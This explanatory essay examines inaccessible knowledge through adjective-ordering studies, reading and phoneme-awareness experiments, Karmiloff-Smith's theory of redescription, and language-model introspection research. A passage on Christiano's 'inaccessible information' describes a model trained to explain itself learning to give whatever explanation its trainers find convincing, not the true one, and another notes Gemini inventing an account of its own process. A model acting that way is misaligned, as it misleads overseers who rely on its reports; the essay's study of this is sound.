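# Inaccessible knowledge: whether a system can examine, label and reason with what it knows, and what this shows about understanding

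## What it means to have knowledge one cannot examine

Inaccessible knowledge is knowledge that guides some of what a system does but is unavailable to the system's other processes. The system may be a person or a language model, which is a computer program that writes text. Most of the older evidence concerns people and comes from psychology and linguistics. Language models write fluently about themselves when asked, and researchers have begun to test whether these accounts draw on what the models know or only resemble the accounts people give.

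Native English speakers say "big red ball", not "red big ball", but cannot give a learner the rule for this order. In the short talk *Gregory Scontras*, the linguist Scontras (2026) makes the same point with "big brown box". Listeners probably could not have explained their preference before the talk, but they already had the knowledge because they knew how to speak English.

Linguists have found the rule hard to state too. Proposals go back at least to 1898. Some list classes of adjective in a fixed order, such as size before colour, while others place adjectives closer to the noun the closer they are to it in meaning. *Subjectivity Predicts Adjective Ordering Preferences* (Scontras, Degen and Goodman, 2017) tested whether subjectivity explains the order. Two people can differ over whether a ball is big without either being wrong, but they will mostly agree that it is red. In the study,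 45 native speakers moved a slider between descriptions such as "the red small chair" and "the small red chair" to mark which sounded more natural, and other people rated how subjective each of the 26 adjectives was. Speakers preferred less subjective adjectives nearer the noun, and subjectivity accounted for 85% of the variance in their preferences. With a wider set of 78 adjectives the figure fell to 51%, or 70% once the researchers had excluded superlatives and four outliers, so subjectivity explains much of the rule but not all of it. Speakers also break the pattern on purpose to mark a contrast ("the RED big ball, not the blue one").

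The people who rated subjectivity were ordinary English speakers, and they could place "big" and "red" on the scale when asked. Speakers can therefore make the judgments the rule relies on, but they cannot access the connection between subjectivity and their own word order.

### Four things a speaker might do

The word "know" refers to several abilities here, and a person can have one without another. Every native speaker acts on the knowledge by choosing the usual word order quickly and without thinking.

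It is harder for speakers to use the knowledge in a task or form other than the one in which they learned it. Psychologists call this kind of use transfer. For example, Arabic adjectives follow the noun, and speakers prefer the reverse of the English order, "box brown big". Someone who could use the English rule freely could predict this, because the less subjective adjective stays next to the noun. Being fluent in English does not guarantee that a speaker could predict it.

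Putting knowledge into words requires labelling it, which means attaching a word or other sign to it so that one can pick it out and reason about it. English speakers have the word "subjective" but have not attached it to whatever determines their word order.

A speaker might also judge whether they have the knowledge at all. Koriat (1995) describes people who cannot recall a name but are convinced that they know it, which psychologists call the feeling of knowing. Koriat (1993) argued from three experiments that people base this feeling on whatever related information comes to mind during the search, correct or not, so it need not come from finding the name in memory. An English speaker may make the opposite error and deny following any rule about adjectives.

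Unlike native speakers, foreign learners of English can often recite the rule for ordering adjectives long before they can follow it with ease. Quartz's *How non-English speakers are taught this crazy English grammar rule you know* reproduces a textbook page from which students in Hungary memorise the order, then think it through when they need it.

### Access, storage and self-report

The accessibility of a piece of knowledge or a capacity is how many of a system's other processes can use it. Accessibility is a matter of degree, as the psychologist Paul Rozin proposed in *Adaptive Evolution Applied to Cognition and the Concept of Accessibility* (1984). Knowledge of adjective order falls somewhere in the middle. A speaker notices that "red big ball" sounds odd and can report that judgment or use it to correct a student's essay, but cannot examine the grounds for it.

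Knowledge is available if the system has stored it, even if the system cannot access it. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, drew this distinction for memory. People who could not recall a word from a list often produced it once they saw the name of its category ("four-footed animals" for "cow"), which suggests that they had stored the word all along. Tulving and Pearlstone used "accessible" to mean retrievable under particular conditions of recall. Rozin's sense is broader, because it treats recall as just one of the processes that might use a memory.

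A self-report is what a system says about its own knowledge, states or processes. Some self-reports are plainly invented. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's language model Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the program had no means of doing. They think the model was most likely imitating human writers' accounts of their work. Even a true self-report may not come from self-examination. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly says it is a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it was trained to say so.

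Introspection is a self-report that depends on the internal state it describes, and not only on evidence open to others. The requirement about evidence is in dispute. Comșa and Shanahan require only that the report be accurate and that the internal state helped to cause it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. The person wakes, looks at the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone in the room could have read the same thermometer. Hunger, the example in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), is different because people know that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own states that an outside observer with the same behavioural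 evidence lacks.

### How a language model stores and uses information

A language model is a neural network, which can be treated here as a very long calculation involving two sets of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are set during training and store what the model has learned, so they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The network computes the activations as it processes a particular input, and they change with every word.

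The model's only output is a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the main phase of training, developers run the model over a very large amount of writing and adjust its weights a little at a time, so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. This procedure does not involve writing down a rule about adjectives.

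Three ways that researchers work with a finished model are relevant here. They can give it a prompt, the text it is to continue or answer, which affects the activations but not the weights. They can fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower set of examples, which changes the weights. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations, rather than its output, to detect information such as whether the sentence being processed is in the past tense.

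Adjective order shows what stored knowledge looks like in such a system. Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of a whole phrase, so a researcher can measure the model's preference as

log P(big brown box) − log P(brown big box)

and a positive result means that the model favours the usual order. Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024), in *Black Big Boxes*, did this for 9,396 phrases from real English text, using the Pythia models, a family of small research models with published training data. The largest of them favoured the order in the original text in 88% of cases when it saw the phrase alone and in 92% when it also saw the words before it. In a mid-sized model the preference had settled after about 1.4% of training. The gap between the two orders was widest at the second adjective: having read "brown", the model gave "big" a very low probability.

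The model's knowledge of adjective order is thus a difference between probabilities. Training rewarded the model for that difference, but did not directly reward it for connecting the difference to its answers to questions about grammar. The model could have learned those answers from discussions of grammar in its training text. It may therefore order adjectives as the native speaker does and recite the rule as the Hungarian student does, without either kind of knowledge necessarily informing the other.

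In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) compared 21 models' answers to questions about grammar with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. They used pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they computed which sentence the model gave a higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. Every model beat chance by both methods, but the two sets of answers agreed at only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models date from 2024 and are weak by current standards, so the exact figure may not hold for newer ones. Still, the result shows that a model can do well by both measures and give different answers to the same question.

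### Out of the system's reach, or out of an observer's

In AI safety research, "inaccessible information" has another meaning, which comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The post *Introduction to inaccessible information* defines it roughly as anything a model knows that an external agent cannot reliably learn. Suppose a model has become good at predicting what Alice will say next by forming a detailed picture of what she is thinking. Its trainers can check its predictions against what Alice says, but they cannot check its statements about her thoughts in the same way. If they train the model to explain itself, it may learn to give whichever explanation they find most convincing, because the training does not distinguish convincing explanations from true ones.

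In this story, the model could still plan with its picture of Alice, reason about it and apply it to new situations, but its trainers have trouble accessing that picture. With adjective order, the speakers have trouble examining their own knowledge. Linguists found the pattern using sliders and counts of real phrases, although the speakers could not explain it. A probe can put a researcher in the linguists' position by reading from a model's activations something that the model does not report.

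A model can give the same wrong explanation because its reporting processes cannot reach what it knows or because it has learned to say whatever convinces people. These two problems are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. The first requires giving the reporting processes wider access, and the second requires making the model more honest.

### What a right answer or a failed explanation can show

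A correct answer is weak evidence of how widely a system can use the knowledge behind it. Jumelet and colleagues counted how often each pair of adjectives occurred in each order in the Pythia models' training data. Choosing the more common order was correct for 86.8% of the phrases, only a little below the models' accuracy. A table of these counts would pass most tests of adjective order, but it would contain no explanation of the order and no answer for pairs missing from the data. On pairs that had not yet appeared in their training, the models reached about 85% at best, so their knowledge extends further than the table's. However, a model could get that far by learning that "big" tends to come early and "brown" late, without representing anything like subjectivity.

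Failure to explain something is poor evidence that the knowledge is missing. Native speakers, for example, often can't explain the grammar rules they follow. In a grammar experiment by Song and colleagues, models with fewer than 70 billion weights picked the grammatical sentence more accurately when the researchers compared probabilities than when they asked a question, so anyone who had only asked would have underrated these models. The larger models did better when asked, so neither method is safe for every system.

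Whether any of these performances counts as understanding depends on what understanding requires. There are three main views. On the access view, a system understands something only if a wide range of its processes, including its reasoning, can use what it knows. On the ability view, reliable performance across a wide enough range of cases is understanding, whether or not the system can examine what produces it. On the internal-structure view, understanding depends on how the system represents the subject internally, and behaviour is only indirect evidence of that.

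## Rozin's theory of access, and the evidence from reading

Paul Rozin set out the idea of accessibility in a 1976 book chapter, "The Evolution of Intelligence and Access to the Cognitive Unconscious". The chapter is about the evolution of intelligence, not about what it takes to understand something. In *More than modularity and metaphor*, Rozin (2010) restated its central point, which is that a mental process that first served a single purpose can become accessible for other purposes.

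Rozin began with abilities that animals have without any instruction, and proposed that intelligence grows partly by putting these abilities to wider use. Intelligence tests had encouraged a different view of intelligence. Kaufman (2011), in *Intelligence and the Cognitive Unconscious*, explains that test designers originally wanted to predict school grades, so they chose questions that measured a general ability to profit from explicit instruction.

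### Specialised abilities and what can use them

In his 1984 abstract, Rozin argues that natural selection favours abilities that solve particular problems, so most abilities should fit the peculiarities of the problem they evolved to solve. He calls such an ability an adaptive specialisation, and gives as examples the highly sophisticated perception and navigation of some species. He allows that some processes may be general, but expects most not to be.

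The desert ant's ability to find its way home is sophisticated but narrow. A foraging ant keeps track of the distance and direction of each stretch of a winding walk, and can then head straight home. This requires combining many measurements into one direction, which is a fairly demanding calculation. Yet as far as anyone knows, the ant can apply the calculation only to its own walking and can use the result only to steer. In Rozin's terms the ability is inaccessible, because it works with so few inputs and outputs. Accessibility doesn't depend on how powerful an ability is, so even a crude ability can be widely accessible if it works with many inputs and outputs.

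Abilities at the other end of the dimension are used by many systems and were described in 1984 as "perhaps available to consciousness". By 2010 Rozin had dropped the "perhaps". He described a range from sharing by two systems to availability to all systems, and equated availability to all systems with conscious access. This claim is stronger because it seems to rule out being conscious of something that only a few processes can use. The evidence from reading mostly concerns the middle of the range and does not depend on which version is right.

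Rozin (1999), in *Preadaptation and the puzzles and properties of pleasure*, applied the idea of accessibility to pleasure as well as knowledge. He thinks pleasure began with the senses of the skin and the body's openings, and later extended to art and to mastering a skill.

### How access widens, and how people lose it

Rozin suggests that part of the evolution of intelligence consisted of abilities moving along this dimension. His example is Pavlovian conditioning, in which a dog learns to expect food when it hears a bell. This kind of learning may have first appeared in one very specific setting and only later become general. He thinks the main mechanism is preadaptation, in which a structure that evolved for one purpose takes on another.

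This can happen in two ways. A second system can share the original circuit, or evolution can reuse the genetic plan for the circuit to build another one. Sharing gives the second system both the circuit's abilities and whatever it has learned. A copy has the same abilities but starts without the original's experience, so it doesn't make anything the animal already knows more accessible. An injury might reveal which had happened, because damage to a shared circuit should disrupt both uses, while damage to a copy should disrupt only one.

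In his 2010 commentary, Rozin responded to the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson, who had proposed that brain circuits routinely take on new uses without losing their old ones. Anderson called this neural reuse, and Rozin thought it demonstrated preadaptation.

Children also come to apply their abilities more widely. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget found that a child who knows that squashing a ball of clay doesn't change the amount of clay may still think, for a year or more, that it changes the weight. Piaget called such a lag a décalage. Rozin interprets it as a sign that a single program is coming to operate in wider and wider domains. He similarly describes some education as getting access to what one already knows.

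Access can also shrink, with age or after brain damage. The neurologist Norman Geschwind explained some disorders as disconnection syndromes, in which an injury cuts the link between parts of the brain that still work. Some patients, for example, can write a sentence but cannot read it back. They still know how to spell the words, and they can often recognise a word when someone spells it aloud, but what they see no longer reaches that knowledge. Rozin regards disconnection as essentially a loss of access. (Blindsight, in which people respond to objects they report not seeing, raises similar questions.)

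### What Rozin did and did not require

One way to test access is to ask whether someone can reflect on what they know, label it and apply it to new cases. The last of these comes closest to Rozin's theory, provided that "new" means a new kind of task. An ant that finds its way home from an unfamiliar spot is still using its navigation for its usual task, so this would not count as wider access.

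Rozin placed reflection at the conscious end of his dimension of accessibility, but he did not require it for access in general. An ability that serves ten unconscious processes is more accessible than one that serves two, even if nobody can reflect on either.

Rozin's 1984 and 2010 summaries of the theory do not include labelling among its conditions. That requirement owes more to later writers such as the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, whose theory of representational redescription ends with knowledge that a child can put into words. Rozin's theory was about intelligence, and its use as a requirement for understanding also came later.

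### Hearing a sound and knowing that it is there

Rozin's example of education as access is learning an alphabet. Letters stand roughly for phonemes, the smallest units of sound that distinguish one word from another. A child who has not learned to read can hear the difference between "bat" and "pat", but typically cannot say that "bat" has three sounds or that the two words differ only in the first. On Rozin's account, a specialised part of the brain already divides speech into phonemes, but it is connected only to the ear and the mouth. A person learning to read has to reach it through the eyes.

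Liberman, Shankweiler and colleagues (1974), in *Explicit Syllable and Phoneme Segmentation in the Young Child*, cite research indicating that infants can tell "ba" from "pa" at one month. They also explain why a child might hear such differences for years without noticing phonemes. In speech, the consonants of "bat" overlap with the vowel, so the same stretch of sound carries information about more than one phoneme, and one cannot cut a recording of the word into a "b", an "a" and a "t". Listeners must recover the phonemes by some automatic process, and they need not be aware of the result. Syllables are easier to count because the vowel at the centre of each one produces an audible peak of energy.

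This causes trouble in the classroom, where a child who knows the sounds of the letters may read "bat" as "buh-a-tuh", which has three syllables and five phonemes. Saying it faster does not turn it into "bat". Liberman and colleagues argue that children can get from the letters to a word they already know only if they are aware that the spoken word has three parts.

### Experiments with children

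Rozin worked on reading before he published the theory. According to a *New York Times* profile by Molly Young, quoted in Language Hat's *Teaching English via Chinese Characters*, he tired of animal studies and began sitting in on elementary school classes in Philadelphia around 1970. Many of the children could not read by second grade.

If such children struggle to read because they have trouble accessing phonemes, they should do better with a script that does not represent phonemes. Rozin, Poritsky and Sotsky (1971) taught eight second-graders with a clear reading disability to read English material written with 30 Chinese characters, which stood for whole words. The children needed only 2.5 to 5.5 hours of tutoring.

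The result is evidence against the children having a general problem, such as being unable to remember which sight goes with which sound. It is weaker evidence that phonemes were the obstacle, because thirty characters are few enough to memorise one by one, whereas an alphabet is a code for every word in the language. Rozin and colleagues also attributed some of the success to the novelty of the characters, which has nothing to do with access. Children who had failed at ordinary reading lessons may have welcomed something different.

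Vision may also matter. *Chinese Ideograms as Intermediaries to Reading* reports an experiment in which better readers recognised briefly flashed Chinese characters more easily than poor readers. Poor readers may therefore have some difficulty even with a script that bypasses phonemes, though the Philadelphia children evidently could overcome it.

Liberman and colleagues tested access to phonemes more directly. They asked 135 children in nursery school, kindergarten and first grade to repeat a word and then tap once for each part of it. About half the children counted syllables, with one tap for "but", two for "butter" and three for "butterfly". The others counted phonemes, with one tap for the vowel "oo", two for "boo" and three for "boot". After some practice, each child worked through up to 42 items, with corrections, and passed by getting six in a row right. The percentages that passed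 were as follows.

| Grade | Mean age in years | Passed with syllables | Passed with phonemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery school | 4.9 | 46% | 0% |
| Kindergarten | 5.8 | 48% | 17% |
| First grade | 6.9 | 90% | 70% |

Even in first grade, no child got all of the first six phoneme items right, while half the children got all of the first six syllable items right. The researchers chose words suited to the children's ages, so unfamiliar vocabulary is unlikely to explain the difference. The difference fits Rozin's claim that access comes in degrees, since children of the same age could examine their speech at one level and not at another.

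The jump in first grade coincided with reading lessons. Liberman and colleagues could not tell how much of it came from the lessons and how much from the children maturing.

### Adults who never learned an alphabet

Adults who cannot read have had plenty of time to mature, so testing them can separate these two causes. Morais, Cary and colleagues (1979), in *Does awareness of speech as a sequence of phones arise spontaneously?*, tested 30 illiterate adults from a poor farming area of Portugal and 30 people of the same background who had learned to read at 15 or later. Half of each group had to add a particular sound to the start of whatever the experimenter said, and the other half had to remove one. For instance, adding "sh" to "uva" (grape) gives "chuva" (rain). Everyone first did 15 practice items, with corrections.

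A person could get from "uva" to "chuva" by searching for a real word that sounds similar, so half of the test items were nonsense words with nonsense answers, such as "osa" and "chosa". Half of the illiterate adults got every one of these wrong, which no late reader did. Late readers who had learned to read after age 25 did about as well as those who had learned earlier, so the ability does not seem to require learning to read in childhood.

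The illiterate adults could handle speech in larger pieces. In a related experiment, Cary and Morais asked 12 people from the same area to reverse the order of two units. The participants succeeded 48% of the time with syllables and 9% of the time with single sounds. They evidently understood what it meant to rearrange speech.

Some of the illiterate adults in Portugal, however, may have failed to learn to read, or never tried, because they were already poor at dividing up speech. Read, Zhang and colleagues (1986) avoided this problem in *The ability to manipulate speech sounds depends on knowing alphabetic writing* by studying adults in Beijing. Since 1958, Chinese primary schools have taught pinyin, a system for spelling Chinese in Roman letters, mostly in about four weeks at the start of first grade. Whether an adult had learned it therefore depended mainly on when they were born.

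The participants worked at the same university as gardeners, cooks, waitresses, tailors and nursery teachers. All could read Chinese characters, which represent meaningful syllables, not phonemes. Eighteen had learned only characters, and 12 had also learned pinyin. The researchers gave them the Portuguese task with Chinese syllables, and the percentages of correct answers in the two countries were very close.

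| Adults tested | Real words | Non-words |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal, illiterate | 36% | 19% |
| Portugal, learned to read late | 89% | 72% |
| Beijing, characters only | 37% | 21% |
| Beijing, characters and pinyin | 93% | 83% |

The characters-only group had spent an average of seven years at school and had been reading for about 40 years, in a language with many rhymes and many words that differ by one sound. Literacy in general therefore does not seem to be enough. The groups were not perfectly matched, since the pinyin learners were 16 years younger on average and had three more years of schooling. But the two groups' scores barely overlapped, and the best scorer in the characters-only group had in fact picked up a little pinyin from her son.

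The ability also outlasted the reading skill. Three people in the pinyin group could read pinyin only poorly by the time of the test, but they still got 14, 17 and 17 of the 20 items right.

### Whether an alphabet opens up knowledge or creates it

These results fit Rozin's theory, but they also fit the rival explanation that speakers have no knowledge of phonemes until they learn an alphabet. Speakers might recognise and produce syllables or words as wholes, and might then learn a new way of describing speech from letters. In that case the illiterate adults failed because they lacked the knowledge, rather than because they could not access it. Some theories of how people remember speech make this rival explanation plausible. Linguists such as Joan Bybee and Janet Pierrehumbert have proposed that speakers store words as detailed memories of the times they have heard them, and such memories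 need not be divided into phonemes.

Both explanations predict that illiterate adults will fail and readers will succeed, so the scores don't show which is right. Morais and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that people who are unaware of phonemes may still use them in listening and that their own results were irrelevant to that question. Morais, Alegria and Content (1987) defined the ability in question as performance on tasks that require intentional analysis of speech, which excludes anything listeners do unintentionally. To support Rozin's theory, one would need evidence that people who cannot yet report phonemes already use them.

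Telling "bat" from "pat" does not show that a listener uses phonemes, because the listener could compare whole syllables. The English plural is better evidence. Speakers add an "s" sound to "cat" and a "z" sound to "dog", and the choice depends only on how the word ends. Preschool children apply the plural to new words, as Morais and colleagues note, so they must be treating the end of a word separately from the rest. Even this does not show that they are using phonemes. The choice depends on whether the vocal cords vibrate during the last sound, and a child's speech system could detect the vibration without identifying the sound as a "t" or a "g".

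Children also show some sensitivity to sounds before they can read. One researcher's daughter was playing with rhymes such as "eggs are beggs" at just over three. Read and colleagues describe work by Bradley and Bryant, who found that children with a better ability to recognise shared sounds before they could read became better readers three years later. Training in this skill put children about four months ahead over two years. Still, a child can notice a rhyme without being aware that every word is a sequence of separate sounds.

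The best reply to the rival explanation begins with the lack of audible boundaries between phonemes in speech. The participants heard the non-words rather than reading them, so those who could remove a "d" from one must have got the division from their own processing of speech. In Beijing, many were relying on a few weeks of lessons taken, on average, 27 years earlier. Those lessons did not present phonemes on their own, because teachers introduced each letter as the spelling of a syllable. Pupils had practised something like adding a consonant but nothing like removing one, and as adults they did equally well at both. It is hard to see how so little teaching could have built a system for dividing up speech from nothing. It could more easily have drawn the pupils' attention to distinctions their speech system was already making.

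One participant who had learned only characters, and no alphabet, got one non-word right on the first attempt and all ten on the second. She seems more likely to have gained access to knowledge she already had than to have acquired it between attempts. But she was an exception, since the thirteen people in her group who tried a second time had a median improvement of zero. The pinyin learners may also have had more practice than four weeks would provide, because primary schools use pinyin for other purposes too.

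Even with this reply, the simplest form of the theory does not fit the evidence well. If the speech system already contained a finished list of phonemes and learners needed only a new route to it, one would not expect 30% of the American children to fail the phoneme test at the end of first grade. Learners more probably use distinctions they can already make to build a new description of speech as a row of separate sounds. This is still access in Rozin's sense, because a new task uses an old ability, but the knowledge changes form. The old ability may change too, though Morais and colleagues left open how far becoming aware of phonemes changes the way people listen.

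### The difficulty of starting the process in evolution

The reading experiments concern what people gain within a lifetime, so they give little support to the evolutionary half of the theory. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have shaped the brain for it, and Liberman and colleagues note that the alphabet was apparently invented only once, out of a script for syllables. Wider access might explain how animal intelligence grew without explaining how reading works, or the reverse.

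Rozin himself pointed to a difficulty with the evolutionary half. He wrote in 2010 that the major challenge is to explain how a preadaptation gets into a "position" from which selection can favour it for a new function. Natural selection can favour a connection only once the connection does some good. The ant's calculation might be useful for another task, but the ant gains nothing from this until the two are linked. Copying the circuit does not remove the problem, because the copy also needs suitable inputs and outputs before it is useful. Accidental links between neighbouring circuits might provide a start, but access would then spread to whatever was nearby, not necessarily to where it would help most. Children learning to read do not face this problem, because a teacher who already knows the alphabet can have them practise linking letters to sounds long before the link is useful to them.

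## The case that understanding requires access

Annette Karmiloff-Smith (1986) argued in *From meta-processes to conscious access* that children can also gain more access to what they know without a teacher, by going back over things they can already do. Her theory describes how a mind might get from using knowledge to examining it, and her experiments supply much of the evidence for the view that understanding requires access.

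People expect someone who understands a subject to be able to use that knowledge for more than one task. Someone who understands seesaws can tell which end will drop, work out where an adult should sit to balance a child, and explain why a badly drawn seesaw would not work. Knowledge that is usable in only one procedure, however reliable, can support only one of these tasks, so on the access view it falls short of understanding.

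In the strongest form of the argument, understanding depends on whether the parts of a system's knowledge are connected, not on whether the system can put them into words. Karmiloff-Smith cites research on children who could repeat the principles of arithmetic perfectly but broke them when they did sums. They had learned the principles from a teacher, and nothing connected these to the procedures they used. On the access view, these children fail to understand arithmetic for much the same reason that a desert ant fails to understand geometry: part of what they know is cut off from the rest.

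### How children recode what they know

Karmiloff-Smith proposed that children copy knowledge they already have into a form that more processes can use, while keeping the original. She called this representational redescription. The copy leaves out some detail. She compared this to a picture-recognition program that describes an image first as points, then as lines and then as shapes. The shape description is better for comparing pictures but no longer contains the points.

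She distinguished four levels.

| Level | What can use the knowledge |
|---|---|
| Implicit (I) | Only the procedure that contains it, which runs as a whole |
| Primary explicit (E-i) | Unconscious processes that compare and link the parts of procedures |
| Secondary explicit (E-ii) | Conscious thought, in the original code, such as images or movements |
| Tertiary explicit (E-iii) | Conscious thought and often speech, through a code shared by different kinds of knowledge |

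*Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription* (Brook, 1998) repeats her example of learning a piece of music. Someone who has just mastered the piece can play it through, perhaps louder or softer, but can change little else. With time the player can start at any point, add emphasis and improvise.

On this theory, implicit knowledge has to be recoded twice before it becomes conscious. If people could inspect whatever they know, it would be hard to explain why children take years to learn to describe things they already do well.

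### Success before examination

Karmiloff-Smith thought that recoding begins only when children have been getting something right for a while, though she accepted that failure helps them to get it right in the first place. The psychologists John Marshall and John Morton had proposed in 1978 that awareness of language comes from a mechanism for detecting errors. Karmiloff-Smith objected that a child would then never become aware of anything it had learned without mistakes.

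Her main example is the French word "un", which means both "a" and "one". At first, a child has a separate procedure for producing "un" in each meaning. The child uses the word correctly, but nothing in the child's mind records that both procedures produce the same word. Once both work reliably, the child recodes and links them. Some children then mark the difference aloud, saying "un mouchoir" for "a handkerchief" and the incorrect "un de mouchoir" for "one handkerchief". Later they drop the "de" and sound as they did at the beginning, but their correct speech now comes from linked knowledge.

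Children go through the cycle separately for each piece of knowledge, rather than reaching it as a stage at a certain age. The same child can therefore be making odd new mistakes with one word while using another as an adult would.

Because correct speech could come from either kind of knowledge, she looked for other evidence in 996 responses from French-speaking children aged 4 to 12. In 514 of these, the children explained why they had said or understood something as they did, and in the other 482 they corrected themselves.

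In one task, a boy doll and a girl doll had the same kinds of toys, but one doll might have several cars and the other just one. The experimenter asked to borrow "the car" or "a car", and the child had to say which doll she was talking to. A child could get this right only by using the article. Yet one child of four and a half explained a correct answer by saying that boys like to play with cars. Children of eight or nine were more likely to point out that the experimenter would have used a different word to the other doll.

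The self-corrections came partly from a game in which children told an experimenter which toy vehicles to put in a garage. One nine-year-old began "my yellow cars" and changed it to "the yellow cars". Only the child had yellow cars, so either phrase would have identified them, but "my" wrongly suggests that someone else had some too. Karmiloff-Smith took such corrections as a sign that the child had linked "my" and "the", because the child was responding to what choosing one word over the other implies.

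The table gives the percentage of self-corrections, and of explanations, that drew on a contrast between words in this way.

| Age | Self-corrections | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 0% |
| 5 | 28% | 0% |
| 6 | 58% | 3% |
| 7 | 84% | 5% |
| 8 | 82% | 15% |
| 9 | 97% | 48% |
| 10 | 100% | 37% |
| 11–12 | 92% | 77% |

She concluded that what children can say about language reflects changes in their knowledge and does not guide those changes. The gap is large, but it does not measure access alone. The percentages are shares of the corrections and explanations that children happened to give, not of the children who could give them. A point about articles is also hard to put into words, even for someone who has noticed it. And a child could have learned from adult speech when "my" sounds wrong, without recoding anything.

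The timing of the corrections is better evidence. Children began to make them after a period of speaking correctly without them. A child who was only collecting more examples of adult usage would have little reason to start hesitating over phrases they already used correctly.

Karmiloff-Smith thought that awareness of grammar plays little or no part in learning to speak. In a pilot study, adults could not explain why they used a pronoun at one point in a story and a full noun phrase at another. She suggested that conscious access would slow down choices that speakers have to make very quickly, so these choices become inaccessible again after children have recoded the words involved. Wider access therefore does not always improve performance, and someone who holds the access view has to accept that a fluent storyteller may not understand their own choices between pronouns and full noun phrases.

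### A false theory and a correct skill

Karmiloff-Smith also asked children aged four to nine to balance blocks on a narrow support. Many blocks had hidden or uneven weights, so they did not balance in the middle. The six- and seven-year-olds kept trying to balance them there. Younger children could do better by feeling which way a block was tipping. When the older children built a house with the same blocks, they balanced all of them.

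She attributed this to the child's goal. When the goal was to balance a block, the children used a theory they could consciously think about, that things balance in the middle. When the goal was to build a house, balancing was only a means, and they used their older, practical knowledge of how to balance things. The house may have been physically easier, since a block may be easier to steady on another block than on a narrow support, but that would not explain why six-year-olds did worse than younger children on the narrow support.

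In this case the children could access a false belief but not their own correct skill. The access view therefore cannot count every accessible belief as understanding. It has to require that a child can reason with the knowledge that works, which these children could not yet do.

### Drawing things that do not exist

In *Constraints on representational change* (1990), Karmiloff-Smith used drawings to test recoding. She asked 54 children aged 4 to 11 to draw a house and then a house that does not exist, and to do the same for a man and an animal. The 4- to 6-year-olds left out parts or changed their size or shape. The 8- to 10-year-olds also moved parts around and added parts from other things, such as wings on a house.

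She thought that the younger children drew a house by following a routine in a fixed order, and that they could not stop halfway or take a piece from another routine. Many researchers have tried to replicate her findings, and Picard and Vinter (2007) review their studies in *Relationships Between Procedural Rigidity and Interrepresentational Change in Children's Drawing Behavior*. Researchers who gave the same open-ended instruction found the same age difference, and combinations such as a winged house appeared at around nine or ten.

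The difference shrank when the instructions were more specific. Spensley and Taylor (1999), in *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility*, asked for particular changes, such as a man with something missing, and found that young children could make every type of change seen in the open-ended task. The children could also make changes in the middle of a drawing, and their drawing order was less rigid than Karmiloff-Smith had predicted. Zhi, Thomas and Robinson (1997), in *Constraints on Representational Change*, asked children aged three to nine to draw a man with two heads, and also found more flexibility than Karmiloff-Smith had reported. Young children who failed often drew two complete men, and there was evidence that some children failed because they misunderstood the request.

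Karmiloff-Smith gave up the claim that children cannot interrupt a drawing routine, and later suggested that they have a series of shorter routines. Some rigidity remains. Picard and Vinter had 240 children aged five to nine draw combinations such as a house with wings or a house that had turned into a boot. Some drew from imagination and others from a clay model, a photograph or a line drawing. Children who were less rigid made more thorough changes, and with age the rigidity declined before the changes reached their best. The rigidity declined because children got better at interrupting the routine early, not because they got better at drawing the parts in a different order.

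A five-year-old's knowledge of how to draw a house is more accessible than the original theory allowed. The child can access the parts of the routine when an adult asks, but usually not when searching alone for something strange to draw. This fits the idea that access comes in degrees, but it is poor evidence for an implicit level that is completely inaccessible.

The knowledge also may not change form at all. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, imagines a child, Paloma, who starts with a routine for drawing people and concepts of arms and legs. She then develops a process that matches the concept of a leg to the step that draws one, so she can leave the leg out. Later she develops a process for rearranging concepts and draws a person with an arm and a leg swapped. She never makes a new copy of the routine. Carassa and Tirassa (1994) similarly argue that the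 theory is about how people use knowledge, not how they represent it.

Abrahamsen acknowledges a difficulty with the alternative. A new general process should help a child with every subject at once, whereas Karmiloff-Smith found that children progress subject by subject. But Abrahamsen also points out that the changes in several subjects come at similar ages, which suggests that they are not entirely separate. Both accounts are compatible with the access view, because in both, more processes come to use the same knowledge. The alternative would count only against the claim that access requires recoding.

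### Knowledge in a network

In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and Karmiloff-Smith applied the theory to neural networks. They argued that a trained network has knowledge "in the system" that is not yet knowledge "to the system". Karmiloff-Smith used the same contrast in *Précis of Beyond modularity* (1994) to describe how information in a child's mind gradually becomes explicit knowledge to that mind.

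Their reason is how a network stores what it learns. Training adjusts many weights together rather than putting each fact in its own place, and each weight contributes to many different responses. This interweaving helps the network handle new cases and keep working when damaged. But in a passage Dennett (1993) quotes in *Learning and Labeling*, they say it also makes the different strands of the knowledge practically impossible to use independently.

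A network built by the psychologist James McClelland provides a simple example. It learned to predict which way a balance scale would tip. The scale has pegs at equal distances from the centre, with weights on one peg on each side. The left side goes down if

weight on left × distance on left > weight on right × distance on right

and the scale balances if the two products are equal. With three weights on the second peg on the left and two on the fourth peg on the right, the products are 6 and 8, so the right side goes down. Young children say the left, because they look only at the number of weights. Older children take distance into account as well.

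McClelland did not give the network this formula, but trained it on problems and their correct outcomes. It responded to the number of weights first and to distance later, as children do. (One reason was that he had given it extra practice on problems in which only the weights differed.)

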